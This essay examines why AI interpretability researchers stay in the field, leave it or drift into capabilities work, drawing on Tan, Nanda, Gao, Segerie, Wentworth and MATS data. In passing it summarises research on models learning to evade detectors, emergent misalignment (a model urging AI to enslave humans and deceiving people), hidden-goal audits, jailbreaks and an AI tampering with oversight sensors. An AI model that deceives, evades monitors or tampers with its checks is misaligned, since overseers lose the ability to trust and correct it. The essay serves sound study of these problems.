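Critics worry that training a model against a detector teaches it to evade the detector. Goodfire's hallucination project used a probe to reward the model during training, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which the training didn't change. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, but the method might not work for deliberate deception. Critics also argue that the training pressure will move to parts of the model that nobody understands yet.

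### How someone could drift into capabilities work

Given the changes at Google DeepMind, an interpretability researcher could conceivably end up in capabilities work without applying for a new job. Suppose someone joined in 2023 to map circuits, worked on sparse autoencoders in 2024, built probes to detect misuse in 2025, and in 2026 made a tool that compares versions of Gemini before and after a change in training. By then they would know a good deal about how Gemini's training works and be familiar to the people who train it.

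Google DeepMind's wider safety team has moved closer to the product at the same time. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to avoid working on Gemini's current priorities because the work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It changed its mind because today's models may closely resemble the ones that will speed up AI research. One of its groups now works with the Gemini teams to put alignment methods into production. Conmy also moved closer to the product, from interpretability to Gemini's post-training, while staying at Google DeepMind.

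A method used in a product is judged on more than safety. The managers MATS interviewed said that a change to reduce harmful outputs must not make a model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. A safety researcher on such a project will spend time protecting the model's usefulness, and will learn how to improve it. In a companion article on promising research areas, Google DeepMind warns that methods which use a model's internals during training would probably need significant success before anyone adopted them, because they require big changes to the usual training systems. A method should meet that standard more easily if it also improves the product.

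Each of these steps has a reasonable safety argument behind it, so the researcher may find it hard to say when their main aim changed. One test is whether they would drop a project on learning that it made Gemini more useful but no safer. If they would carry on, they have probably moved to capabilities work, even if their employer and job title haven't changed.

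## How researchers explain staying or leaving

Career records rarely include reasons, but a few researchers have explained in public why they stayed in interpretability or left it.

### Daniel Tan's route out of circuit research

The fullest account by someone who left is Daniel Tan's *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (30 December 2024). Tan describes giving up mechanistic interpretability for research that mostly observes how models behave.

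Tan wanted to know how powerful AI systems think, including what goals and beliefs they have. Sparse feature circuits seemed to offer a way to find out. The method traces circuits between the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, which should be easier to interpret than whole attention heads. Tan became convinced that such methods would let people understand language models from end to end.

At a hackathon, Tan built a tool for visualising these circuits. Tan then joined the training phase of Neel Nanda's stream for the summer 2024 MATS programme and worked with Jacob Drori to extend the method to more of the model. The results were mildly promising, but Tan came to think that existing sparse autoencoders might not be good enough to reveal useful circuits.

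Tan also searched Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, for the circuits that make it refuse harmful requests, and found little of interest. The sparse autoencoders Tan used were trained on the base model, the version before it is trained to act as an assistant, and contained no useful refusal features. Later research confirmed that this kind of autoencoder misses refusal, possibly because a base model has had little training in refusing.

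A simpler method did better on the same problem. Google DeepMind cites the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, and that removing it makes the model comply. Tan's failed search was therefore evidence against one way of studying a model's internals, and weaker evidence against studying them at all. Tan admits that these findings weren't very good and did little to settle specific questions. But they left a general impression that models' internals are too messy for any current theory to explain.

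In January 2025 Tan started a full MATS fellowship under Owain Evans, whose research Tan admired. One of Evans's best-known results is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't work out that B is A. Researchers can show this without looking inside the model.

Tan could easily have stayed in interpretability. In reply to a reader, Tan mentioned strongly considering two other MATS streams, whose mentors had looked for goals and planning inside models that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban. Tan would have been "pretty happy" in either, but one of the mentors seemed to be giving up the chess work. Tan would have counted as staying in interpretability with one of those mentors, despite having the same low opinion of circuit research.

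### Slow progress, distant questions and poor fit

Tan's first complaint was slow progress. Tan thought the most interesting circuit found in any language model was still the one from 2022 that completes a sentence about Mary and John. If the approach worked well, Tan argued, researchers would already have mapped many circuits in open models with seven billion parameters, but they couldn't agree on what a feature was. Tan also worried that circuit researchers study the model alone, while AI products increasingly combine it with tools and other software. This second concern is a weaker argument for Tan's move, because the experiments by Evans that Tan praised also test single models.

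Tan also felt the work was too far from the questions that mattered. Tan thought learning how a model does arithmetic was worthwhile only if it helped explain higher-level reasoning, and saw little sign that it would.

The third reason was personal. After about six months, Tan had made little progress, and blamed a shortage of mentors and collaborators, poor self-management and mediocre research taste. But the biggest problem was motivation, because Tan didn't enjoy working on basic methods and preferred testing other people's claims. Tan and colleagues had done this in a 2024 paper, where they found that steering vectors often fail at the task they were made for.

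These reasons are hard to separate, since someone who finds the basic mathematics of interpretability dull will probably judge the field's progress more harshly. Optimism about interpretability was growing when Tan left, partly because of start-ups such as Goodfire, so Tan wasn't following a trend. Tan also felt conflicted about leaving. A year later, Nanda's team publicly reached a similar verdict on ambitious interpretability. This somewhat supports Tan's judgement, but the two opinions aren't independent, because Tan had trained in Nanda's stream in the year Nanda was losing confidence.

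Readers also raised short timelines, the expectation that very powerful AI will arrive soon, as a reason. One commenter on *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* said that mechanistic interpretability would clearly be the best approach given plenty of time, but probably couldn't scale up fast enough. Tan agreed that this was the crux. Tan had just discussed it with another researcher, Logan Riggs, who expected better AI to make ambitious interpretability possible in time to align or monitor powerful systems. Tan thought this was very optimistic.

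Riggs's view looks somewhat stronger now. By December 2025, Google DeepMind had reported that researchers had made some interpretability investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out, though this is still far from agents explaining a whole model.

### The "mech interp bubble"

In remarks cut from the essay and posted underneath it, Tan wrote that "the mech interp bubble is real". Tan had noticed researchers drifting towards topics that made sense within the field but had little to do with important problems outside it. Tan thought that anyone working on sparse autoencoders outside a big lab was probably producing work that interested only other interpretability researchers, and that people in the bubble tended to use interpretability methods whatever the problem was. Tan suggested talking to people who work on something else.

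The description fits the charge that newcomers ignore threat models, but it comes from one person's experience. Tan also said that not every interpretability researcher was in the bubble and that niche work could still be valuable.

Tan was unsure how much of the interpretability training was useful elsewhere. Tan had learned little about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing fast code for large experiments, but had learned to guard against self-deception, to improvise and to "sprint to the graph", which means getting a first shareable result as quickly as possible.

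Google DeepMind gives a more positive account and agrees that habits of careful investigation carry over. It also values skill with model internals, but that skill is less useful to someone who, like Tan, moves to research that hardly uses them. Members of Nanda's team had spent years at a company that trains large models, so they had more chance to learn the engineering that Tan missed.

The gaps don't seem to have held Tan back for long. By 1 March 2025, two months into the fellowship, Tan was second author on a new result and had posted a list of open problems arising from it.

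### Tan's work since 2025

Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in several models, most strongly in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, though none misbehaved consistently.

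Interpretability researchers soon took an interest in emergent misalignment. Google DeepMind lists preventing it, without changing the training data, as an example of a good test for interpretability methods. So Tan may have given the field a more useful problem after leaving it than while working in it.

Tan went on to study how training shapes a model's character. Tan is first author of a 2026 paper on inoculation prompting, listed in ML Anthology. The researchers add an instruction to show an unwanted trait to the training data, and the model then shows less of that trait when the instruction is absent. Tan also co-wrote a 2026 paper on training models to report their own hidden objectives. In summer 2026, Tan wrote several posts on whether model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave, are reliable enough to learn from.

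This is a clear change of agenda, but it could easily be missing from a database. MATS lists Tan as the fellow on the emergent misalignment paper, so anyone who inferred fellows' starting points from their MATS projects would conclude that Tan began in behavioural research and stayed there.

Writing on 29 August 2026 in *How I made my career choices*, Tan (2026) lists a doctorate, the MATS fellowship and its extension, a short time leading an independent group, a job at the Center on Long-Term Risk and a current post on the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. Finding the right kind of work took about a year and a half. By this account, Tan needs freedom to choose projects, prefers a senior role at a small organisation and burns out easily, which became clear during the two training programmes. Tan also wants to stay outside AI companies because they restrict what their researchers can publish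 and their incentives could distort researchers' thinking.

The 2026 essay answers a broader question than the 2024 essay and doesn't discuss whether circuits were a dead end, so the two don't contradict each other. But someone who read only the 2026 essay would attribute Tan's career almost entirely to temperament, while someone who read only the 2024 essay would attribute much of it to the failings of mechanistic interpretability.

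### Neel Nanda's smaller hopes

Nanda lost faith in much the same thing as Tan, but he stayed. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described moving from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism".

When he entered the field four or five years earlier, he had heard that nobody could understand neural networks, and found this depressing. Then he saw Chris Olah's research on image models, which had found individual neurons that responded to curves or to pictures of Donald Trump. His own early work on a small network that had learned modular addition encouraged him further. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours.

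The network had taught itself to treat each number as an angle on a circle. For numbers *a* and *b*, it used identities such as

*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)*

where *w* is a multiple of 2π/*p*. Adding the numbers adds the angles, and a full turn returns to the start, so the remainder comes out automatically. Nanda worked this out from the network's weights. After finding such a tidy algorithm in a network that nobody had designed, he thought it possible that researchers could understand everything important in larger models too. Tan mentions the same kind of result as an example of something neat that doesn't matter much in itself.

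Large language models turned out to be very messy. Nanda had hoped that researchers might one day understand enough of a model that the rest would be too small to hide deception. He no longer expects that, though he doubts any other method can guarantee a model isn't deceptive either. He compares such a guarantee to proving that a person will never betray you.

He also thinks it was right to try. He says he went from seeing a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of "a medium big deal". That change doesn't necessarily make the work less worthwhile, because a 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 has the same expected value as a 50% chance of one worth 10.

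Recent results gave Nanda reasons to stay. A team at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several groups to find it, and a group using sparse autoencoders won. Nanda and his colleagues also studied jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's training to refuse. They found that a jailbroken model's activations often still marked a request as harmful even while the model helped, so a probe on those activations could catch the request. Nanda now wants to use interpretability to help test models, monitor them in use with little compute, and work out what went wrong after an incident.

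It was also easier for Nanda to stay because he led a team and could change its programme. In a December 2025 talk, he said that his team chose problems that suited interpretability researchers' strengths, which he called a much broader test than whether the work was interpretability. A trainee without a team or permanent job can't redefine the field in this way, and has to look for a mentor who is already doing something else.

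### Leo Gao's case for staying ambitious

Four days after Nanda's team announced its change of direction, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of the goal the team had given up. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully. The essay gives Gao's personal opinion and is more argument than autobiography.

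Gao's first reason is that behaviour alone often can't reveal what a model is doing, for instance whether it is scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values, whereas a proper debugger can reveal at once how many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. The second reason is that future AI will probably differ greatly from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of foreseeing when it will fail.

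Gao also disagrees with Tan about progress. The 26 attention heads in the 2022 circuit had 64 channels each, and the circuit left out many of the model's other components. Gao's team trained new models to have simpler circuits, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The team also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text instead of only examples of the task.

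The comparison favors the new work because the team built models that were easier to understand, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one. Gao acknowledges this but expects the approach to extend to existing models. The next goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which is tiny by current standards.

Gao also reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding. Gao takes this to mean that the field has clear targets and plenty of room to improve. Someone in Tan's position would expect the same scores from a field that was stuck, so researchers can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to leave.

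One reader objected that full understanding is impossible because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any human mind could hold. This reader saw little difference between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability if the aim is only to answer particular questions better, but still liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue. Another reader thought ambitious work had more potential, partly because it might be harder for models to evade than simple detectors.

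### Leaving for evaluations, activism and public criticism

Some people leave and then come back. One researcher left METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, in 2023 and worked partly on ambitious interpretability before returning in August 2024. The researcher later called leaving a mistake, though a reasonable one at the time. The projects had been interesting, but the ideas behind them "weren't that great". The researcher had organised a workshop so crowded that fire rules kept people out, but its value for AI safety was unclear. The researcher had also underestimated what METR's resources made possible.

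William Saunders left OpenAI because of his concerns about the company. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, reports him saying that he hadn't wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI". According to ARC Evals (now METR), Saunders researched interpretability and how to supervise advanced AI at OpenAI, then joined ARC Evals. His move to an evaluations organisation doesn't necessarily mean he had lost interest in looking inside models. On 17 September 2024, he gave evidence at a US Senate hearing on AI oversight, published as *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). He had worked at Ought, an AI research organisation, before OpenAI, so interpretability may not have been his first safety work.

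Joseph Miller moved from interpretability research into activism. As a research engineer at FAR.AI, Miller contributed to a July 2024 paper showing that scores for how well a circuit explains a model depend partly on the methods researchers choose. About a year later, Miller began working mostly on PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a global pause in AI development. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, published on 5 June 2026, Miller argues that public pressure may be humanity's only way to avoid extinction.

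Miller's review of the year doesn't mention interpretability, so it doesn't support a link between the paper and the departure. Miller probably isn't an interpretability entrant in the strict sense, because FAR.AI lists an earlier paper of Miller's on defeating a superhuman Go program. Miller may not stay in activism either. PauseAI UK had no funding secured beyond June 2026, and a biographical note to Miller's *The story of AI might be this* (2026) says that Miller would start a doctorate at Oxford that autumn.

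A comparable account by someone who went from interpretability to capabilities work is harder to find. The closest is probably Andy Jones's brief description of moving between projects at Anthropic.

### What a newcomer could have known

Some of these reasons depend on facts that a newcomer could learn in advance. Others depend on experience.

| Reason | Who gave it | When someone could know |
|---|---|---|
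| Doubts about the method | Tan, Nanda | Mostly after trying it, in their case; from published accounts since about 2024 |
| Short timelines | Tan | Before entry |
| Poor personal fit | Tan | After months of work |
| Too few mentors or collaborators | Tan | Partly before entry |
| A better opportunity elsewhere | Tan, the METR researcher | When it appeared, or in hindsight |
| Distrust of an employer | Saunders | After working there |
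| More faith in public pressure | Miller | Before entry |

Newcomers can now learn about doubts over the method earlier. In 2022, they couldn't have read that sparse autoencoders would disappoint, because researchers hadn't yet tried them on large language models. A newcomer in 2026 can read Tan, Nanda and Gao in an afternoon. Later entrants who choose ambitious interpretability should therefore be less likely to leave simply because it disappoints them, although no data exist to test this.

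A belief in fast AI progress can be a reason to stay or to leave. Faster progress leaves less time for basic research, which was Tan's concern, but AI may also help finish that research, as Riggs hoped. Nanda's team gives extra weight to work that would be useful within two to five years, but says it would want quick feedback even if artificial general intelligence were 20 years away.

Fit is the hardest to judge in advance. Nanda thinks a weekend project teaches newcomers more about whether they want to do interpretability than a lot of reading does. That is probably true, but a short project can mislead. Tan did a hackathon at the height of enthusiasm, and the lack of motivation became clear only after months of slow results. A trial long enough to include some failure would be a better test.

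None of these people said they left because they couldn't find a job in interpretability, but that doesn't show the reason is rare. MATS's follow-up of its extension fellows found some who had no paid work but wanted to stay in AI safety. People who leave because they run out of money may be less likely to write about it than people who change their minds, since it makes a less interesting essay and is probably more embarrassing to publish.

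### Who writes about leaving

Most researchers change direction without publicly explaining why. The public records of Kevin Wang and Arthur Conmy, for example, include a good deal about what they worked on after circuits but little about why they changed. The few who do explain their careers in public tend to write well and have a reputation that interests readers.

Readers also favour some explanations over others. Tan's essay on the failings of mechanistic interpretability has 119 points from forum users, while the one on temperament and working conditions has 29. The first has had much longer to collect votes, but it also makes a claim about a whole field, which gives strangers more reason to read it. Anyone who relies on popular posts to learn why researchers leave will read more about failed methods than about burnout.

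Writers also explain their choices after they know the outcome. Tan had already secured a place with Evans when the 2024 essay appeared, and Gao and Nanda were defending programmes they worked on. All three had reasons to make their choices look consistent, though their arguments may be sound. An account written before the decision, such as a fellowship application or a private career plan, would be better evidence of what the person believed at the time.

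People who join capabilities teams may be the least free to explain why, because AI companies control what their staff publish. They would also be writing for former colleagues who might think the move was harmful. Because they stay silent, outsiders can't tell whether they lost faith in safety research, needed a job or preferred the work.

*An AI safety career switch postmortem*, by a former software developer whose attempt to enter the field failed, advises readers to base their decisions on a good survey of people who have tried rather than on one person's story. MATS could start such a survey for interpretability entrants by asking alumni who have changed agenda when they decided to and what other options they had.

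## Whether people drawn by the puzzle engage with threat models

Daniel Tan's remark about a "mech interp bubble" is a mild version of a common criticism of people who enter AI safety through interpretability. Critics say that interpretability attracts people because it is absorbing, and that these people keep choosing problems because they are interesting. According to this criticism, they seldom ask which harm their work would prevent, so they stay in the field too long or drift into work that has little to do with safety.

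Any of these claims could be true without the next, since people can love a subject and also know why it matters. Critics have offered numbers only for the first claim, such as ARENA's project counts, which show that newcomers liked interpretability. Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability researchers can describe a threat model, or compared them with people who work on evaluations or control.

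### The honeypot

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses for newcomers to AI safety, made a detailed version of the charge in 2023. He called interpretability a "honeypot" for junior researchers. He thought it was very good at recruiting technical people, but that most of them would then do more good elsewhere, unless they were unusually well suited to it.

Segerie included himself in the criticism. He wanted to use his background in mathematics and machine learning, and took up interpretability "without asking too many questions". He also thought he had steered too many students towards it. In one talk, he described several ways AI could cause a disaster and then presented some interpretability research. Someone told him afterwards that they didn't see the point of the research, and he had no good answer. This is the most direct first-hand statement of the claim that people skip the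 question of harm, but it is one person's story.

Segerie proposed starting from particular disasters and asking whether interpretability was the best way to prevent each one. Many researchers, for example, hoped to use it to detect deception. Segerie objected that no single feature inside a model is dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising guns. He expected that deception would be much easier to catch by reading a model's written reasoning, and he thought governance work was more urgent than either method.

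These objections concern whether interpretability works, and a researcher could reject them after thinking carefully about threat models. Segerie's essay began as a reply to Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI, including audits before release and better evidence for regulators. So Nanda, the most prominent mentor in the field, had publicly asked what the work was for. A list of 20 possible benefits could also be a sign that someone chose the work first and looked for reasons afterwards. In one entry, Nanda asked whether interpretability needed such a justification.

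Starting from threat models doesn't guarantee good judgement either. By 2026, Google DeepMind was preparing for models whose written reasoning people could no longer follow, which would weaken Segerie's preferred alternative. Segerie later became more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which had disappointed Nanda's team. He still thought his essay was right about the field's priorities.

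### How tractable problems win

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, offers a different explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He argues that the field rewards people for working on problems they can make progress on, whether or not those problems matter. He calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

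Wentworth imagines two researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and joined a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which is right. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results, which he and his funders see as progress, so he carries on. Wentworth thinks these results do nothing to solve the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives, but funders can see results much more easily than they can measure whether those results help with such problems.

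Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on tractable ones. In each funding round, 10% of the first group and 70% of the second have something to show, and everyone else leaves. If *n* is the number of rounds, the share of the remaining researchers who work on hard problems is

*0.1ⁿ / (0.1ⁿ + 0.7ⁿ)*

In this example, it falls from 50% at the start to 12.5% after one round and 2% after two, even though nobody has changed their motives or stopped thinking about harm. A field full of tractable projects is therefore poor evidence that its members don't think about harm.

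Wentworth thinks individuals are partly to blame. A third invented researcher, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin and goes back to something easier. She might later justify this by saying that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem. Wentworth says that, most commonly, she never asks whether the easier work helps at all, because the people around her treat it as useful.

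Wentworth's is probably the clearest statement of the claim that researchers avoid asking what their work would prevent. He gives no count to support "most common". He also assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, and apologises for speculating about what other researchers are thinking.

Wentworth's account fits the charge against interpretability entrants less well than it first appears. None of his three characters works on interpretability, so the argument applies to any agenda that produces quick results. Carol fails by giving up on a hard puzzle, which is nearly the opposite of loving puzzles too much. Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he says see ways into the hard problems where others see none, and many of them would presumably enjoy the work.

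The argument also implies a different career pattern. Fully reverse-engineering a language model is hard and produces few visible results, so people who attempt it should tend to leave. Tan's move from circuits to experiments on models' behaviour, which produced a notable result within months, fits this. On Wentworth's account, interpretability would lose its most ambitious researchers early and keep those with a steady supply of small findings. The charge that entrants "stay too long" could only be true of the second group.

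In a separate forum debate, one participant applied the streetlight criticism to interpretability, saying that many people now in the field hadn't understood the alignment problem well enough to notice when they were working on the wrong thing. Another participant replied that only 100 to 1,000 people worldwide did interpretability as a day job. With so few researchers, a question might be neglected because nobody has reached it yet.

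### The defence of curiosity

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Segerie in 2023 that basic science shouldn't be judged by whether its uses can be named in advance. People who first studied electricity couldn't have described its applications, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo considered interpretability the best available way to reach a principled understanding of how neural networks work, and thought that was reason enough to do it. But he agreed with Segerie that newcomers were probably giving it too much weight, given how many junior researchers had chosen interpretability projects.

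Segerie answered that the argument would justify almost any research. The objection is strong because people remember Galileo and forget the curious scientists whose work led nowhere. Ngo could reply that interpretability had already uncovered general facts about neural networks. He mentioned superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. That supports interpretability in particular, though it doesn't settle how many people should work on it.

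In December 2025, after Nanda's team announced its change of direction, Ngo complained that a "generation" of AI safety researchers had ended up with "a very marginalist mindset". He meant that they sought modest reductions in risk and had stopped trying to understand intelligence well enough to solve alignment. He partly blamed the habit of judging research by its expected impact, which he associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

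In this comment, Ngo was objecting to too much reasoning about impact, so it isn't evidence against puzzle-driven entrants. He described mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, as nearly the only parts of AI safety that seemed reliably good to him. He also said that most of the complaint wasn't about Nanda's team. He came to regret the word "marginalist" because it blurred the difference between engineering work that might prevent a disaster and work that didn't aim to, such as producing evidence to persuade politicians.

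Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from the kind of engineering Ngo was criticising. If that is also true of AI safety, researchers need to know which harm they are trying to reduce, because modest improvements are worth making only where they reduce that harm. If Ngo is right, a newcomer absorbed in how networks work may be doing what the field needs most. Segerie and Ngo both worry about catastrophe, but they would give that newcomer opposite advice.

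Some experienced researchers take a middle position. In the 2023 debate, one interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind listed several ways the work might help, such as letting AI systems criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. But this researcher seldom chose projects by working backwards from those uses, because it was hard to predict which tools several more years of work would produce. They preferred to test methods on practical tasks, where a mistaken explanation would show up as a failure. Someone like this might have a clear reason for the research as a whole but do badly on a questionnaire that asked which harm each project would prevent.

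Another defence is that interest in the puzzle can lead people to the wider problem of AI safety. According to ARENA's organiser, participants, most of whom did interpretability projects, left the course with a higher opinion of technical safety research as a whole. This gives the defence some support, but a better opinion of the field after a few weeks doesn't show that anyone had developed a threat model.

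### Other reasons to choose interpretability

The charge also assumes that people choose interpretability because it is absorbing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) suggests less flattering reasons. It quotes interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who observed in 2024 that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

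Job prospects may have mattered too. Before its careers fair in winter 2023-24, MATS asked fellows which organisations they wanted to meet, and the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Ryan Kidd of MATS thought this was natural, since 44% of the cohort worked on interpretability and several of the best teams were at those companies. A reader suspected that people also chose subjects that frontier labs worked on because they wanted to work there. Ngo suggested that many people chose interpretability because they couldn't see an alternative that looked as promising.

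These motives should lead to different later careers. People who came for the puzzle should stay while the problems remain interesting, even if funding moves elsewhere. People who came for a job or a mentor should go where there are openings, and people who saw no better alternative should leave when one appears. Much of the movement since the early 2020s fits the last two patterns at least as well as the first, because many researchers changed subject when their employers or mentors did.

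According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle language, have a separate complaint that interpretability trainees "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues, and so reinvent existing methods. Someone with a detailed threat model could neglect the literature in the same way.

### What MATS asked its fellows

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring threat-model thinking. Interpretability was the largest subject in that cohort. Halfway through the research phase, every fellow had to submit a plan describing a threat model or risk factor, how the research would address it, and the work involved. Ten MATS alumni graded the plans. The median mark was 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for each of the other two parts.

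Most fellows could therefore explain which harm they had in mind when asked. But they wrote the plans several weeks after starting the research, and mentors had often shaped or assigned their projects. Many fellows also reused the text in grant applications, which gave them a reason to make it persuasive. A plan written this late could contain the after-the-fact justification that Wentworth describes. Fellows in Nanda's stream were prompted earlier, because his training course included discussions of questions such as whether mechanistic interpretability is useful.

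Attendance at MATS's strategy discussions is less encouraging. The programme held seven weekly sessions on subjects such as how hard alignment is and how to prioritise safety research. The median fellow went to four, and 57% would have preferred fewer sessions. Feedback from fellows suggests reasons other than a lack of interest. One found the material too basic for people who already followed the debate, another had deadlines, and many wanted better-run discussions. Fellows could already opt out, and MATS planned to make the sessions opt-in from the next cohort.

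Mentors also scored how strongly their fellows were motivated by reducing the risks from AI, which MATS calls value alignment. Kidd reported a median score of 8 out of 10, with 85% of fellows scoring at least 6. A score of 5 meant that a fellow was partly motivated by safety but might switch to something else entirely if safety work became too inconvenient.

MATS didn't publish the scores by subject, but the overall scores limit how low those for interpretability could be. About nine of the 63 fellows scored 5 or lower. If 44% of the cohort, or about 28 fellows, worked on interpretability, then 19 of them (68%) would have scored at least 6 even if all nine low scorers were in that group. Most interpretability fellows in this cohort therefore seemed to their mentors to care about the risks. In the worst case, every weakly motivated fellow would have chosen interpretability, which would still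 be a serious difference from other subjects.

Kidd published one breakdown of the scores, by where mentors worked. Of the fellows who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a frontier lab, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. Kidd suspected both that these mentors were stricter and that their fellows were less committed. A commenter thought the second explanation much more likely. Some interpretability mentors, including Nanda, worked at frontier labs and others didn't, so the breakdown doesn't show how scores varied by subject.

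The ratings may also reflect mentors' general opinion of a fellow. According to *MATS fellow selection*, a single "overall quality" factor accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in mentors' evaluations of later cohorts. A mentor impressed by a fellow's experiments probably gave them a higher score for motivation too. A person can also be strongly motivated to prevent a disaster without having a specific account of how it would happen.

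### Whether experts agree on the threat

Any test of whether newcomers understand the risks needs a standard for a good answer, and experts disagree about what that is. FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 specialists, held between February 2023 and March 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight can't be counted on either side, because the interviews were loosely structured and not everyone discussed every subject.

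Some interviewees were more worried about slower damage, such as extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. One was mainly concerned about people misusing models that anyone can download. The interviewer looked for experts who had varied opinions and were easy to reach, so the sample was not random. Everyone in it took catastrophic risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and pessimistic organisation.

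The experts interviewed were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance, and evaluations that study only a model's behaviour. The interviewer had asked them to explain how their preferred work would reduce the risk, so choosing interpretability is weak evidence that someone hasn't thought about harm. A handful of the experts objected to the exercise because they felt that people in AI safety already spent too much time on such explanations.

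MATS gave its summer 2026 applicants a narrower test, asking them to rank several risks from AI and scoring them from 0 to 100 on how closely their order matched a reference list. *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (MATS, 2026) compares these scores with streams' choices. It belongs to the same unsigned set of analyses as *MATS fellow selection*, which dates from 10 May 2026. The set very probably comes from inside MATS, because it uses anonymised applications and confidential mentor evaluations and was meant to help design the autumn selection process.

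| Applicants, by risk score | Average score | Share that at least one stream ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Top fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

A stream "ranked" an applicant when it put them on its list of people it might take, which didn't guarantee an offer. The top fifth of applicants by score were about four times as likely to be ranked as the bottom fifth. Even so, the score was a weak guide to any one person's chances. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Around 40 of the roughly 188 ranked applicants came from the bottom two fifths.

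The analysis concludes that the score mattered mostly in the early stages, when an automated screen and scoring system reduced the number of applicants, and had little effect once streams were choosing applicants. Its figures don't clearly support this. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the final stage, the 65% figure fell only to 61%, and the margins of error overlap.

These figures show whom MATS selected, not what those people did afterwards. They also measure agreement with a list. Someone who had memorised the standard view would do well, but an applicant who had thought hard about the risks and reached an unusual conclusion would lose marks, as some of the experts in FAR AI's interviews might have. The number of AI safety courses and programmes applicants had taken part in barely predicted whether a stream would rank them, so the score at least captured something that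 a CV didn't.

MATS already has the data to compare interpretability applicants' risk scores with those of other applicants. The nearest published analysis, MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, separates the streams by subject but covers only skills, such as mathematics and software engineering. If interpretability applicants had much lower risk scores than applicants to control or evaluations streams, that would be the first quantitative support for the charge that they ignore the risks. If the scores were similar, critics would need to explain why these applicants rank the risks in the same order as their peers.

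### A study that would test the charge

A proper test would compare researchers who entered through interpretability with people from the same cohorts whose first AI safety work was in evaluations or control. It would also match the two groups on mathematical and research skill, since interpretability streams select heavily for both.

Before a mentor gave them a project, applicants would describe one way AI could cause serious harm, explain how the research they hoped to do would make it less likely, and say what result would persuade them to stop. They would also rate how much they would want to do the research if it had no bearing on safety, to separate enjoyment of the work from concern about safety. Two graders with different opinions of interpretability would mark the answers for how specific and coherent they were, without a reference list and, as far as possible, without knowing the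 applicant's subject.

Let *T* be a person's mark for the threat model, *E* their enjoyment score and *I* a variable that is 1 for interpretability and 0 for other subjects. The researchers could then estimate

*T = a + bI + cE*

If the charge is right, *c* should be negative, meaning that people who enjoy the research more give worse accounts of the harm. If *c* is close to zero, enjoyment and concern are compatible, as the field's defenders believe. A negative *b* would mean that interpretability applicants give worse accounts than others who enjoy their subject just as much.

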